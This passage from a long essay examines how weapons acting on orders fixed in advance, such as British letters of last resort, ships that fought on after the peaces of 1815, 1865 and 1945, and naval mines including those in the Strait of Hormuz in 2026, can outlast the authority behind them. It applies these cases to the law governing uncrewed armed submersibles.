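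Live authority belongs to the office of prime minister. When the office changes hands, nobody needs to deliver anything to the submarine, because the crew act on any authenticated message, whoever sent it. They don't need to have met the new prime minister or agree with the voters' choice.

The authority in a sealed letter is tied to the paper itself, so it changes only when somebody replaces or cancels that letter. On 20 July 2026, Burnham had current authority over the submarine at sea, but the only sealed instructions aboard were Starmer's.

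If a British prime minister survives an attack, he or she decides whether to launch, and the letter stays shut. In a crisis the prime minister can name deputies to take over that decision if he or she dies. Starmer's letter would have mattered only if an attack had killed Burnham and any deputies and destroyed the rest of the chain of command before the submarine came home. That was very unlikely, so old letters pose little practical danger, even though submarines routinely carry them.

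An uncrewed vehicle without a working link has no such protection, because it acts throughout the mission on authority fixed before departure, even while the new government is functioning. To reproduce the British arrangement, a designer would have to give the vehicle a way to receive live orders and a rule that those orders always take priority.

### American and French practice

The United States relies more heavily on authorization given at the time. It extensively uses Permissive Action Links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from working until the crew receives a code from higher headquarters. Naval Gazing traces them to fears in the 1960s that a unit in the field might start a nuclear war on its own. Because a strike on headquarters could leave working weapons unusable, the Americans maintain an elaborate communications network that includes several types of converted airliner.

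A weapon that can't fire without a fresh code is much less exposed to a change of government, because whoever releases the code is in office when it is released. But people who worry about losing contact have a reason to weaken the code lock. Naval Gazing explains the well-known claim that the American codes were all zeros for many years in this way.

Britain has no such locks on its Trident missiles. Gower links this to the letters, since a captain with no surviving superiors couldn't get a code from anyone. He infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies. Any weapon meant to act after its government has gone silent must also carry everything it needs, so the government has to give up such locks, the most reliable way to prevent the use of old orders.

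Naval Gazing looked into French procedures in July 2026 and found little of interest, so it is unclear whether a French president leaves anything comparable aboard a submarine or what happens to it when the president changes.

### What a crew adds to stored orders

The first step of the 1983 procedure would be easy to automate, because a computer can time four hours of silence at least as accurately as a naval officer. The crew are useful for working out what the silence means, since a storm, a broken receiver or a failed transmitter can also cause it. They can test their own equipment, search for foreign stations, and consider whether the last news they received suggested a war was coming.

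Radio 4's long-wave service ended in June 2026. A crew who had sailed that spring with the station on their list of checks would have lost the signal. Because the closure was planned, the navy could have warned them, and even without a warning an officer might have remembered hearing about it. A program that tested for the same signal would have treated the closure as evidence of an attack until somebody changed the program.

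Crews can also doubt what they are told. Launching a British missile takes several officers working together, and according to Naval Gazing, other crew members would almost certainly intervene if they hadn't seen a proper order or confirmation that the letter applied. Copies of one program can't check each other this way, because they share the same stored rules and would all make the same mistake unless the designers deliberately built them differently.

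Finally, a submarine crew has time to wait. The 1983 brief contrasts submarines with the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombers, which would have to take off to survive and would then run short of fuel. The air force commander could therefore order retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could reach no political leader. The fleet commander had no such power, because his submarines could stay hidden until somebody with authority made contact. Today's missiles are normally untargeted and at several days' notice to fire, which also discourages haste.

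Long endurance lets orders go out of date, but it also removes much of the pressure to act before anyone can confirm them. An uncrewed vehicle could have the same benefit if its designers programmed it to wait when its orders are in doubt. They would have to make that choice in advance, because there is no crew aboard to make it later.

### Crews make mistakes, and nobody elected them

In 2004 a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes, and submarines on patrol reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly. Forces News repeats the story without naming a source. If the story is true, it shows that the people who are supposed to catch a false alarm can also start one, because a crew treated a minor electrical fault as a possible sign of national destruction. Later checks would presumably have exposed the mistake, and nobody is known to have ever opened a letter of last resort.

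Officers who question an old letter may also question a valid order from a new prime minister whom they dislike or barely know. A habit of doubting orders therefore won't reliably lead officers to do what the current government wants, although doubt can prevent a disaster. The usual example is the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, which a later section discusses.

A captain who knows about a change of government may still not know whether to obey the old prime minister's letter. Suppose he had opened Starmer's letter in September 2026, knowing that Burnham had taken over. If he obeyed it, he would be following someone who no longer held office. If he set it aside because he thought Burnham would have chosen differently, he would be guessing at a dead man's wishes from whatever news had reached him at sea. Burnham would have had no say in either decision, and there would be no surviving government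 to question the captain afterwards.

The difficulty is clearest when a prime minister chooses to let the submarine's commander use his own judgment. Gower describes Britain as unusual among nuclear powers because its armed forces have no formal role in deciding whether to launch, beyond advising on what is technically possible. This option would hand the whole decision to one naval officer. If the prime minister then left office during the patrol, the officer would be exercising discretion that the new prime minister might never have given him.

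## Ships that fought on after peace was made

Before radio, any warship on a distant cruise could be carrying outdated orders, much like a submarine with a former prime minister's letter aboard. The captain sailed with written orders, and months could pass before he learned that his government had made peace. Diplomats allowed for this delay in their treaties.

### Different deadlines for different seas

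The Treaty of Ghent ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States. Negotiators signed it on 24 December 1814, and ratification in Washington followed on 18 February 1815, according to Scriptorium's *Concluding Operations*, a chapter from Theodore Roosevelt's history of the naval war. Under Article 1, as given in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, hostilities were to cease everywhere once both sides had ratified. Article 2 required both governments to send out orders for this immediately. It also set a deadline for each region, after which captors had to return any ship taken there.

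| Waters | Days after ratification | Deadline, counted from 18 February 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Off North America, from 23° to 50° north and as far east as 36° west | 12 | 2 March |
| The rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 20 March |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 | 30 March |
| The South Atlantic, down to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 19 April |
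| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 19 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 | 18 June |

Each government had to return ships and cargoes that its side took after the deadline for the waters where they were captured. By implication, captors could keep what they had taken earlier. The deadlines settled only who kept a captured ship, regardless of what the captor had known. They didn't permit anyone to go on fighting after hearing of the peace, because Article 1 had already ended the war. Other states also set deadlines by region. A convention printed in The London Gazette allowed twelve days in the Channel and the North Seas, one month from there to the Canary Islands and the equator, and five months in the rest of the world.

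The case of the American sloop Hornet shows why a fixed date was useful. She captured a British warship, the Penguin, near the South Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha on 23 March 1815, 33 days after ratification. The limit there was 90 days, because the island lies slightly south of the Cape's latitude, so the capture stood. Fifty years later a British writer was still claiming that the Hornet's captain had learned of the peace beforehand from a neutral ship. William Skiddy, who had boarded the neutral ship and interpreted for its captain, swore an affidavit that no one on the Hornet had heard of the peace until she reached port around the end of June. The US secretary of state, William Seward, forwarded it in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*. Skiddy was defending his own ship from memory, and his account was hard to check, but under Article 2 the capture was valid whether or not the captain knew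 of the peace.

If Skiddy was right, the news took about 130 days to reach the Hornet, by which time even the longest deadline in the treaty had passed. If she had captured a merchant ship in late June, her government would have had to return it, even though her captain could not have known the war was over.

### USS Peacock and Nautilus, 1815

The Peacock left New York with the Hornet in January 1815, a month after the signing at Ghent. She burned three captured ships in the Indian Ocean that spring, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) i*. On 30 June she met the Nautilus, a smaller brig belonging to Britain's East India Company, in the Sunda Strait off Java, six weeks after the deadline for those waters had passed.

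According to the USS Constitution Museum (2015), Charles Boyce, who commanded the Nautilus, had just received official confirmation of the peace. He sent his master across with the news, and another boat came out from the shore. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, took both crews prisoner. They told him that President Madison's own proclamation would prove that peace had been made. Warrington hesitated, then ordered Boyce to lower his flag, and opened fire when Boyce refused. The first broadside killed two men, and the second killed more.

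Warrington suspected a trick, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. He had some reason to, since the Peacock was flying British colours to deceive the Nautilus. According to the museum's less favourable account, he wanted "a little brush" with the British. Either way, he had the correct information before he fired and could have asked to see the proclamation.

He gave the brig back the next day, as Article 2 required, and an American court of inquiry cleared him. The treaty made no provision for the dead and wounded. Boyce lost a leg, and the East India Company paid his pension. Article 2 also did not provide for payment when a ship taken after the deadline no longer existed.

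### CSS Shenandoah, 1865

The Shenandoah was a Confederate raider with orders to destroy the New England whaling fleet. She was in the western Pacific when General Robert E. Lee surrendered his army in Virginia on 9 April 1865. According to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2012), she captured 25 ships between 27 May and 28 June, most of them near the Bering Strait.

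The captured whalers brought news of the defeat. Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War* quotes the diary of William Whittle, the executive officer, who accepted that Richmond might have fallen but did not believe "one single word" about Lee's surrender. President Jefferson Davis was already in prison when the captain, James Waddell, seized on Davis's proclamation of 4 April announcing a new phase of the struggle.

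On 2 August the Shenandoah met the Barracouta, a British merchant ship thirteen days out of San Francisco. Her newspapers confirmed that the Confederacy had lost the war, as Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020) recounts. Waddell disarmed his ship and sailed 17,000 miles to Liverpool, where he surrendered on 6 November. He then wrote to the British foreign secretary that, because the news came from an enemy port, he would have given it little consideration if an Englishman had not confirmed it. The Spectator took this to mean that he had heard the same news from his prisoners and ignored it.

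Waddell had a better excuse than the magazine allowed, because nobody was left to recall him. James Bulloch, the Confederate agent who had sent him out, wrote on 19 June to warn him of the situation, but sent the letter through slow British consular channels and felt unable to tell him what to do with the ship. The Times asked how Waddell could expect notice from an office that, if the reports were true, no longer existed. It thought he should have put into the nearest neutral harbour to check. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, enclosed the article in *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*.

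The Confederacy collapsed without a treaty, so there was no ratification date and no list of deadlines after which captures became invalid. If the Treaty of Ghent's time limits had been applied from the date of Lee's surrender, captures in the Bering Strait would have been valid until 7 August 1865. Waddell, who commanded the Confederate raider Shenandoah, made his last capture on 28 June, so his delay was not unusual by the standards of 1814.

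Britain, which had been neutral in the war, eventually compensated the United States for the damage done by the Shenandoah and other Confederate raiders, after an international tribunal ordered it in 1872 to pay $15.5 million in gold. DIPublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)* shows that the arbitrators, by three votes to two, held Britain responsible for everything the Shenandoah did after leaving Melbourne on 18 February 1865, because officials there had negligently let her recruit sailors. The ruling applied equally to ships she took before and after Lee's surrender.

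### German submarines, 1945

By 1945 a government could broadcast to its whole fleet at once. At 3.14 p.m. on 4 May, Admiral Karl Dönitz, Germany's head of state after Hitler's death, ordered all German submarines to cease hostilities and return to base. The official British history, which Hoheisel and Huxmann (2000) quote, puts 45 of them in the Atlantic at the time. Many did not receive the message, and some received it but disregarded it.

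On 5 May 1945, hours after Germany ordered its U-boats to stop attacking, U-853 sank the American collier Black Point off Rhode Island and killed 12 of her crew. US forces sank U-853 early the next morning. A few hours later they sank U-881 with all hands. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* (2020), U-881 probably never received the order, so her crew may have died following orders that were out of date.

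Late on 7 May 1945, the German submarine U-2336 torpedoed two merchant ships in a convoy off the Firth of Forth. Two men died on the Avondale Park, according to Scottish Shipwrecks, and seven on the Sneland I, according to Minnehallen's *DS Sneland I*. The submarine's commander later claimed that he had never received the order to stop fighting, and it remains uncertain whether he had. British detection cables on the seabed had picked up his approach, but the watchkeepers ignored the signal because Germany had signed a surrender that morning. The surrender did not take effect until the following night.

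The commander of U-2326, in the same waters that week, acted differently. He had left Norway about fourteen hours before Dönitz's broadcast, and his report, in the U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*, describes radio reception as almost impossible. Just after midnight on 10 May he heard on Norwegian radio that Germany had capitulated. When a large convoy passed two hours later, he still wasn't sure the news was true, but he held fire because of it. He did not surrender on the news alone, and complete instructions reached him only on the night of 11 May.

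### What changes when the captain is a machine

All these captains could learn of the peace from people their own governments had not sent, but an uncrewed vehicle has only the channels its designers give it. If it accepts only coded orders from headquarters, it will attack a convoy like the one U-2326 let pass. Designers could let it hold fire on weaker evidence than it needs to attack, since wrongly holding fire usually means only a missed target. But an enemy could then fake that evidence, the kind of trick Warrington said he feared.

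A machine has one advantage over Waddell, which is that it has no cause to believe in and will obey a valid recall if one arrives. But somebody must still send the recall, and a collapsing government may be unable to. The Allies dealt with this in 1945 by making the German command transmit the surrender instructions itself and repeat them every two hours. They also demanded copies of every German naval code, as the University of Pennsylvania's *German Surrender Documents* show.

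Damage done after peace is also harder to undo when an autonomous weapon does it. The Shenandoah took 38 ships, and the only deaths on her voyage were two of her own crew, from illness. Raiders could usually frighten a merchant ship into surrendering, so a late capture mostly meant lost property, which governments could return or pay for. A torpedo sinks the ship with people aboard. A modern treaty could promise money to their families, but a government whose sailors have just died may not accept that the attack fell within a period of grace.

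Nobody chose the delay in 1815, because news could reach the Peacock only as fast as a ship could carry it. Today a radio signal crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, and much of the remaining delay depends on how often the navy has scheduled the vehicle to listen. A fair deadline would therefore depend on the contact schedule instead of the distance. If the submersible in the invented strait listens once a week and headquarters needs a day to prepare a message, news of the ceasefire of 8 March should reach it by 16 March, and the enemy frigate could wait until then to go home. If the submersible misses half its weekly contacts at random, headquarters needs seven attempts, or about seven weeks, for a 99% chance of reaching it. That is longer than the Treaty of Ghent allowed for the Mediterranean.

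The other side might reasonably refuse to wait that long. When peace was made at Ghent, both navies faced the same winds, and neither gained much by being hard to reach. A navy that today chooses rare contact for the sake of stealth would be asking its former enemy to bear some of the risk. A treaty could address this by making the owner pay compensation for any attack after the ceasefire, even one before the deadline. Navies would then have a reason to keep their weapons within reach.

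### Listing weapons still out of contact

A ceasefire could also require each side to list the weapons it has not yet been able to contact. The surrender terms of 1945 included a similar requirement. German officers had to hand over charts of all their minefields within 48 hours, along with the positions of submarines based in Norway and their orders for future movements. Submarines at sea had to surface, stay on the surface and report their positions uncoded.

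Germany had lost and could not refuse, but two governments agreeing to a truce might, because either may expect to fight again. A list of positions would let the other side find and destroy the weapons if the truce failed, as the Hormuz truce did within months. Even without positions, the list would reveal how long the weapons last and how often they make contact. It might also confirm that a government had sent armed vehicles into a neutral country's waters.

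A list can also be wrong. Iran reportedly could not have given an accurate list of its own mines in April 2026. The other side also cannot easily tell whether a list leaves out the best weapons. A press report of 14 May 1945, preserved in Papers Past's *On the Seas*, warned that it might take months to account for a missing submarine, even if the German navy cooperated fully. One German submarine reached Argentina that August, though its crew had chosen to go there instead of surrendering.

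The Treaty of Ghent did not require either government to reveal where its ships were. It named whole seas and gave a date for each. In a modern agreement, each side could declare broad areas that ships should avoid until a stated date, and accept liability for any attack outside those areas or after that date. A government could hide where its weapons were by making the areas larger than necessary. That works better in the open ocean than in a strait, where even a small closed area can stop trade. The declaration would still reveal something about the weapons' contact schedule, but it would also keep watchkeepers alert until the date had passed. That alertness might have saved the nine people who died off the Firth of Forth.

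## Naval mines that outlast their wars

A naval mine operates on a single order, set when it is laid, until it explodes, stops working or is cleared by a diver. Truver (2014), in *An Act of War?*, calls the mine "a terrible thing that waits". By his count, 15 of the 20 US warships that enemies have sunk or seriously damaged since the Second World War had hit mines.

The submarine commanders of 1945 could learn of the surrender by radio, but an ordinary mine has no receiver, so nobody can update its order. The order usually has no end date either. At the earlier illustrative rate of four order-changing events a year, a mine that stays live for ten years would spend about nine years and nine months under a superseded order. The model ignores truces that collapse, but this hardly matters for a mine left over from a finished war, because a peace treaty usually lasts longer than a truce.

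### How a mine waits, and how it can stop

The naval scholar Emma Salisbury explains in Hindustan Times' *US clearing Iranian mines from Strait of Hormuz to get traffic moving* that any mines in the strait are more likely to be on the seabed, or floating below the surface on a cable moored to it, than on the surface, where films tend to show them. A mine on the seabed is normally an influence mine, because no hull will touch it. A moored mine can be either a contact mine or an influence mine.

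A mine's type affects how long it can last. An influence mine has to power its sensors for as long as it waits, so it can't fire once its battery is flat. In some contact mines, the collision produces the firing current, so there is no battery to run down, and the mine stays dangerous until the sea gets into the casing or the explosive decays.

A self-neutralization mechanism makes a mine or torpedo harmless after a set time or event. A timer is the most predictable kind, because the navy picks the date before laying the mine and can tell others. Designers can also rely on the battery running down, though nobody can predict the day, or perhaps even the month, when it will fail. A moored mine can carry a switch that disconnects the firing mechanism if the mooring cable breaks and stops pulling on the switch.

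None of these devices responds to a peace agreement. A mine laid at the start of a war with its timer set for six months will disarm halfway through a one-year war, but will stay live for five months after a one-month war. The navy has to guess how long the war will last, and if it fears losing the mine's protection too early, it will set the timer for longer.

A mine that can't fire still holds its explosive, and it looks the same on sonar as a live one. Clearance teams therefore have to treat every mine as live, including those that their timers have disabled.

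### What the Hague Convention requires

Russia and Japan laid so many mines in their war of 1904–05 that international rules seemed necessary, chiefly to protect neutral trade and merchant ships, according to the introduction to *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines* (1907) on a Swedish legal website. The preamble to the resulting treaty, *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), states that a complete ban was impossible. Article 1 instead bans weapons that stay dangerous for too long.

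| Weapon | When it must become harmless | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | At most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it | Any ship that meets it within the hour |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring | A mine whose mooring holds |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark | A torpedo that hits a ship its government no longer wants to sink |

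The one-hour rule comes close to a limit on the age of information. A mine must switch off within an hour of the moment somebody last had control of it, regardless of whether it is near a shipping lane or the war is still going on. Such a strict rule made sense for drifting mines, which a current can carry to a neutral coast.

Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". A navy can easily evade this ban by claiming it also hoped to catch a warship. Even so, France and Germany refused to accept the article when they ratified the treaty.

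Articles 3 to 5 cover the work that Article 1 leaves to people. Under Article 3, states that lay anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger zones are as soon as military needs permit. Article 4 puts the same duties on neutral states that mine their own coasts and also requires them to give notice in advance.

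Article 5 requires each state to do its utmost to remove its own mines when the war ends. If a state laid anchored mines off the other side's coast, it must tell the other side where they are. Each side must then clear its own waters as quickly as it can.

The diplomats of 1907 knew that many navies did not yet have mines that could meet these standards. Article 6 let those navies keep their existing stock if they converted it "as soon as possible", but set no deadline. The Ottoman delegation refused to promise even this, declaring that it could not commit itself to "improvements that are not yet universally known" and would accept no limits on how the empire defended the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus.

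### Why an anchored mine has no expiry date

Article 1 does not require an anchored mine to become harmless while it stays anchored. Article 3 requires governments to try to disarm such mines within a limited time, but it doesn't specify how long. Because Article 3 requires only effort, whereas Article 1 is a prohibition, a government that tried and failed to disarm its minefield would have complied. The duty to remove mines begins only when the war ends, and governments may argue for years about when that happened.

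The reason for the difference is practical. An anchored minefield is useful because it stays in one place, where its owner can chart it and guide friendly ships around it. With a fixed expiry date, the owner would have to re-lay the field every few months, perhaps under fire. The treaty permits anchored mines on the assumption that someone is watching them or has at least recorded where they are. If that assumption is wrong, an anchored mine is about as uncontrolled as a drifting one, yet the law still sets no date by which it must expire.

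The 1907 Hague treaty on naval mines doesn't cover influence mines, which are the mines navies would now most want to limit. Its title and almost all its operative articles refer to "automatic contact mines", and influence mines fire without contact. An influence mine stops working when its battery runs out, but nothing in the treaty prevents a designer from using a bigger battery.

### A treaty that has never strictly applied

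Article 7 has weakened the convention more than any gap in its wording. Under it, the rules apply only between states that have joined, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties". If one belligerent has not joined, the rules do not bind any of them, even those that have.

Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study for the US Naval War College's law journal, found that the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. The convention applies only if every country in the war is a party to it. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's record as keeper of the treaty, does not list Russia as a party, though Russia fought in the First World War from the start. Nor does it list Poland, the first country Germany invaded in 1939. Italy signed but never ratified.

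According to the same record, the United States ratified the convention in 1909, Iran signed it in 1907 but never ratified it, and Israel is not listed. As a treaty, the convention therefore did not bind any party to the war that began in February 2026. The same is true of Russia and Ukraine in the Black Sea, since neither is listed.

Customary law, the rules that governments follow because they believe the law requires it, can also bind states. It applies even to states that have signed no treaty on the subject. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines despite its faults, although there has been little state practice since 1945 to go on. Much of that influence came through the San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of war at sea that legal and naval experts drew up in the 1990s. Haines considers the manual an extremely useful guide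 to what governments would probably accept, and sees signs that its articles on mines are becoming customary law.

The Lieber Institute's *Damn the Torpedoes!*, an article on mines in the Black Sea, goes further, holding that the convention's provisions now have "binding legal authority" as custom, even for states that never joined. Plotnikov, in *International Law on Naval Mines*, also considers Ukraine's position under both the convention and custom.

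These views differ mostly on detail. Few governments would defend laying mines that drift forever, so the principle that a loose mine should become harmless is probably secure as customary law. It is much less clear that custom includes the one-hour limit, because showing this would require many navies to keep to that limit and say so. A limit on how long a weapon may act alone would face the same problem, since it needs a specific number and custom preserves general principles much better than exact figures.

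Modern military manuals also restrict where mines may be laid. Pedrozo (2024), in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, reports that they forbid mines in neutral waters but allow them beyond neutral territorial seas if neutral ships have another reasonably safe route. A minefield might meet that condition when it is laid and fail it a month later, because some of the mines have drifted or the other route has closed, but the mines would continue to operate as before.

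### Twenty live mines out of a thousand

Even if each timer has only a 2% chance of failing, a navy that lays 1,000 mines can expect 20 to stay live after the expiry date. The failure rate and the number of mines are illustrative, and real failure rates could be much higher or lower.

If the timers fail independently, the number of live mines will usually be between about 12 and 29. The chance that all 1,000 have switched off is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or less than two in a billion. The navy would need timers that fail only about once in 100,000 to have a 99% chance of no live mines.

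In smaller fields with the same timers, the chance that at least one mine stays live is about 80% for 80 mines and still 33% for 20.

The timer is still worth having. If clearance teams then searched the field and found 95% of the mines, they would miss about 50. Timers would leave about one of those live instead of all 50. There would still be a 63% chance that at least one live mine remained, so a cautious harbour authority couldn't call the water safe, but a ship crossing it would face about 1/50 as much danger as it would without timers.

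A second mechanism would help in the same way. If a battery cut-off also fails in 5% of mines, and for unrelated reasons, only one mine in the 1,000 is expected to stay live despite both. But it is hard to guarantee that the failures are unrelated, because both devices sit in the same factory-sealed casing, and a leak or corrosion may disable them together.

The average number of live mines is also less reassuring when mines can share a fault. If all 1,000 timers came from one batch with a 2% chance of a design flaw that stops every timer, the expected number of live mines would still be 20, but there would be a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 1,000. Testing a few mines from the batch would reveal such a flaw. It would be much less useful for detecting random failures, because a sample of 50 mines with a true failure rate of 2% has a 36% chance of showing no failures.

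An armed submersible with an expiry date has the same weakness. A navy with ten such vehicles needn't worry much about a 2% failure rate, since there is an 82% chance that all ten stop on time. If a future navy scatters a thousand small ones with the same failure rate, about 20 can be expected to stay active past their expiry date, as in a minefield of that size.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

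Earlier sections largely follow the American account of Iran's mines, but whether Iran laid any has been disputed since March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Clearing Strait of Hormuz of mines could take 6 months* (2026) reports that Iran began laying mines that month, and that Iran's deputy foreign minister denied it. In April a senior US defence official told members of Congress in a classified briefing that there might be 20 or more, and that Iranian forces had floated some of them into place remotely with GPS. The Pentagon's spokesman called the published account of the briefing inaccurate.

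Evidence that the mines are real comes from Iran as well as from American officials. In early April Iran's Revolutionary Guards told ships to pass close to Larak Island to avoid sea mines, according to The National's *US says it began setting conditions for 'mine-clearing' mission* (2026). In June Iran agreed to a memorandum with the United States under which Iran would clear mines from the strait. The text appears in Annahar's *Washington publishes US-Iran agreement ending hostilities and reopening Hormuz*.

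A government might say such things as a bluff. "You don't even have to have lain mines," Salisbury told reporters; people only need to believe they are there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* (2026) called the mines "speculated, but not confirmed". But *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a Pakistani survey vessel made one confirmed sighting in May. According to the same report, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, published an estimate in June of about 80 mines in the main shipping lanes.

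Iran therefore almost certainly laid some mines. Nobody has published a reliable number, and the two estimates differ by a factor of four.

It is harder to tell what happened to the mines when the fighting stopped, because the fighting kept resuming. During the April ceasefire, Iran's foreign minister said that the strait would reopen subject to "technical constraints". Chihi (2026), in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*, takes this as an indirect admission that Iran couldn't find all of its mines. The Revolutionary Guards' navy laid more in the week of 20 April, while the truce was still in force, according to a US official and another source in Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026). If so, somebody with authority in Tehran still wanted the strait mined, and the orders behind the March mines had not clearly been superseded.

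A better example began on 14 June, when Pakistan's prime minister announced that both sides had permanently ended military operations. The memorandum committed Iran to its "best efforts" for the safe passage of commercial ships and made it responsible for the mines. Hague Convention VIII, which didn't apply, gives the same responsibility to the same party in similar words. Any mine in the lanes was then a threat to the safe passage its government had just agreed to support. According to a UN transcript, the head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) said on 26 June that mines still kept ships out of the lanes the agency had established in 1968. The IMO later told its council that 136 ships with 2,900 seafarers had left by two other routes.

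The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). The mines' orders had been out of date for at most two weeks. The mines are not known to have sunk anything in that time, but they kept the normal route closed throughout the ceasefire.

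### Clearing the strait

In April the Pentagon reportedly expected clearance to take six months and thought it unlikely to begin before the end of the war. US forces started that month and worked for four to four and a half months, with fighting both before and after the June truce. According to the Financial Times report, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar, mostly at night. Small teams of divers could then attach an explosive charge to a suspected mine, or a robotic underwater craft could destroy it. US forces cleared about one mine every two days if they removed all 80 in the higher estimate, or about one a week if there were only 20.

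In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, announced that his forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. Kazianis (2026) points out in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* that Cooper did not say how many mines they had found and that his statement covered only those lanes. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats in the region, still warned that week of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes, according to Schuler (2026) in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*.

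Shipowners had reason to be wary of official assurances. President Trump said in April that Iran had removed the mines or was removing them, four days before the briefing that included the six-month figure. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in August that only Iran knew where the mines were, which is hard to reconcile with the reports that Iran didn't know. A cleared lane can also be mined again. According to the US military, on 30 August its forces struck launchers on Larak Island that were about to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait.

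Iran has kept claiming successes for its mines. On 25 November the Revolutionary Guards said that two tankers had caught fire after hitting them (Shafaq News, *Naval mines ignite two oil tankers near Hormuz*, 2026). Stickings and Watkins (2026), in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, report that Iran was by then making such claims daily and that naval experts were sceptical of them. The Joint Maritime Information Center counted 17 tankers struck in the strait between 1 and 26 November, but no official authority had confirmed that any had hit a mine (Khaleej Times, *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?*, 2026). The latest attacks it listed involved unidentified projectiles.

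The fear of mines therefore did much to close the sea lane. War-risk insurance for a typical supertanker rose to as much as ten times the pre-war price, or about $10 million, although missiles and drones account for part of that. Even if a timer has switched off a mine, insurers need other evidence that it is off, and the state that laid it may prefer to leave them in doubt. Self-neutralization can reopen a sea lane only if the other side trusts the mechanism, which probably requires a neutral party to have tested it before the war.

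### Whether a waiting submersible is a mine

The submersible in the invented strait also waits for a ship that matches a stored description. If it is legally a mine, its owner has a duty to warn shipping and to remove it after the war. If it is classified as something else, the owner has different duties or almost none.

International law has no agreed definition even of a mine, so Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* uses NATO's, which covers "an explosive device laid in the water" or on the seabed to damage or sink ships, or to deter them from entering an area. The submersible has that purpose, but it carries explosive devices and is not obviously one itself. It also steers itself into position and can return.

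These differences are less clear-cut than they look. The mines that Iran reportedly floated into place by GPS also travelled to their positions, but nobody doubts that they were mines. Navies have also built mines that hold a torpedo and release it when a submarine comes near, so a weapon that carries torpedoes can still be a mine.

The 1907 rule requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss their mark. It fits the submersible badly, even though the submersible could be called a slow torpedo because it moves under its own power and attacks underwater. Until it chooses a target, the submersible has no mark to miss, so the rule would not require it to become harmless.

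A navy might prefer to call the submersible a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as one commanded by a commissioned officer and manned by a crew under military discipline, but the submersible has nobody aboard. The navy could reply that an officer ashore commands it, but that is hard to argue when he can't reach it for a week at a time.

The table applies the 1907 rules by analogy, since the convention itself covers only contact mines and torpedoes.

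| Label | The rule it would bring | Effect on a submersible with weekly contact |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored mine | Harmless one hour after control ends | It disarms an hour after each contact and stays disarmed for the rest of the week |
| Anchored mine | Harmless if it breaks loose, and its owner removes it after the war | It can wait, armed, for as long as it holds to the seabed |
| Torpedo | Harmless after a miss | The rule limits only the torpedoes it fires |
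| Warship | No expiry rule | It can stay armed throughout, and its government answers for what it does |
| None of these | Only the general law of war | Its owner must still take precautions, with no time limit |

The first two rows show that the old categories fit poorly. The same vehicle would have to disarm while hovering but could rearm once it dropped anchor, although its orders would be equally old in both cases.

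The last row does not mean a navy may do whatever it likes. When Britain ratified the convention, it declared that a practice does not become lawful merely because the convention does not prohibit it. A government could cite that position to object to a weapon that nobody had thought of in 1907.

An American official could also keep the submersible outside both the US directive on autonomous weapons and the rules on mines by classifying it differently at home and abroad. The directive excludes mines, so it would not cover the submersible if the official classed it as one. The official could then argue abroad that the mine rules don't apply either, because the submersible can move and tell ships apart and so is not a mine.

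The underlying disagreement is whether the law should classify weapons by how they are built or by what they do. Those who favor classifying by construction argue that the mine rules were written for a device that can't move or distinguish a frigate from a ferry, and that a submersible with good sensors poses less danger to neutral ships. This is a fair point about misidentification, but a submersible with out-of-date orders behaves like a mine, so the duties in Articles 3 and 5 seem the right ones to borrow. The one-hour rule seems unsuitable, because a vehicle that had to disarm an hour after each contact would be of little use to a navy that wanted it to wait.

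The submersible would be far easier to remove than a real mine. The United States needed divers and more than four months to clear mines from a few shipping lanes. A submersible's owner could order it home with one message, if the message reached it.

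## How an order reaches a submerged craft

A single message could recall an armed submersible, but ordinary radio doesn't work under water. Dissolved salt makes seawater a good conductor, so a radio wave that enters it drives small electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. Higher frequencies lose their energy faster. Navies therefore have to use very low radio frequencies or sound, or bring an antenna to the surface.

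### How far radio gets into seawater

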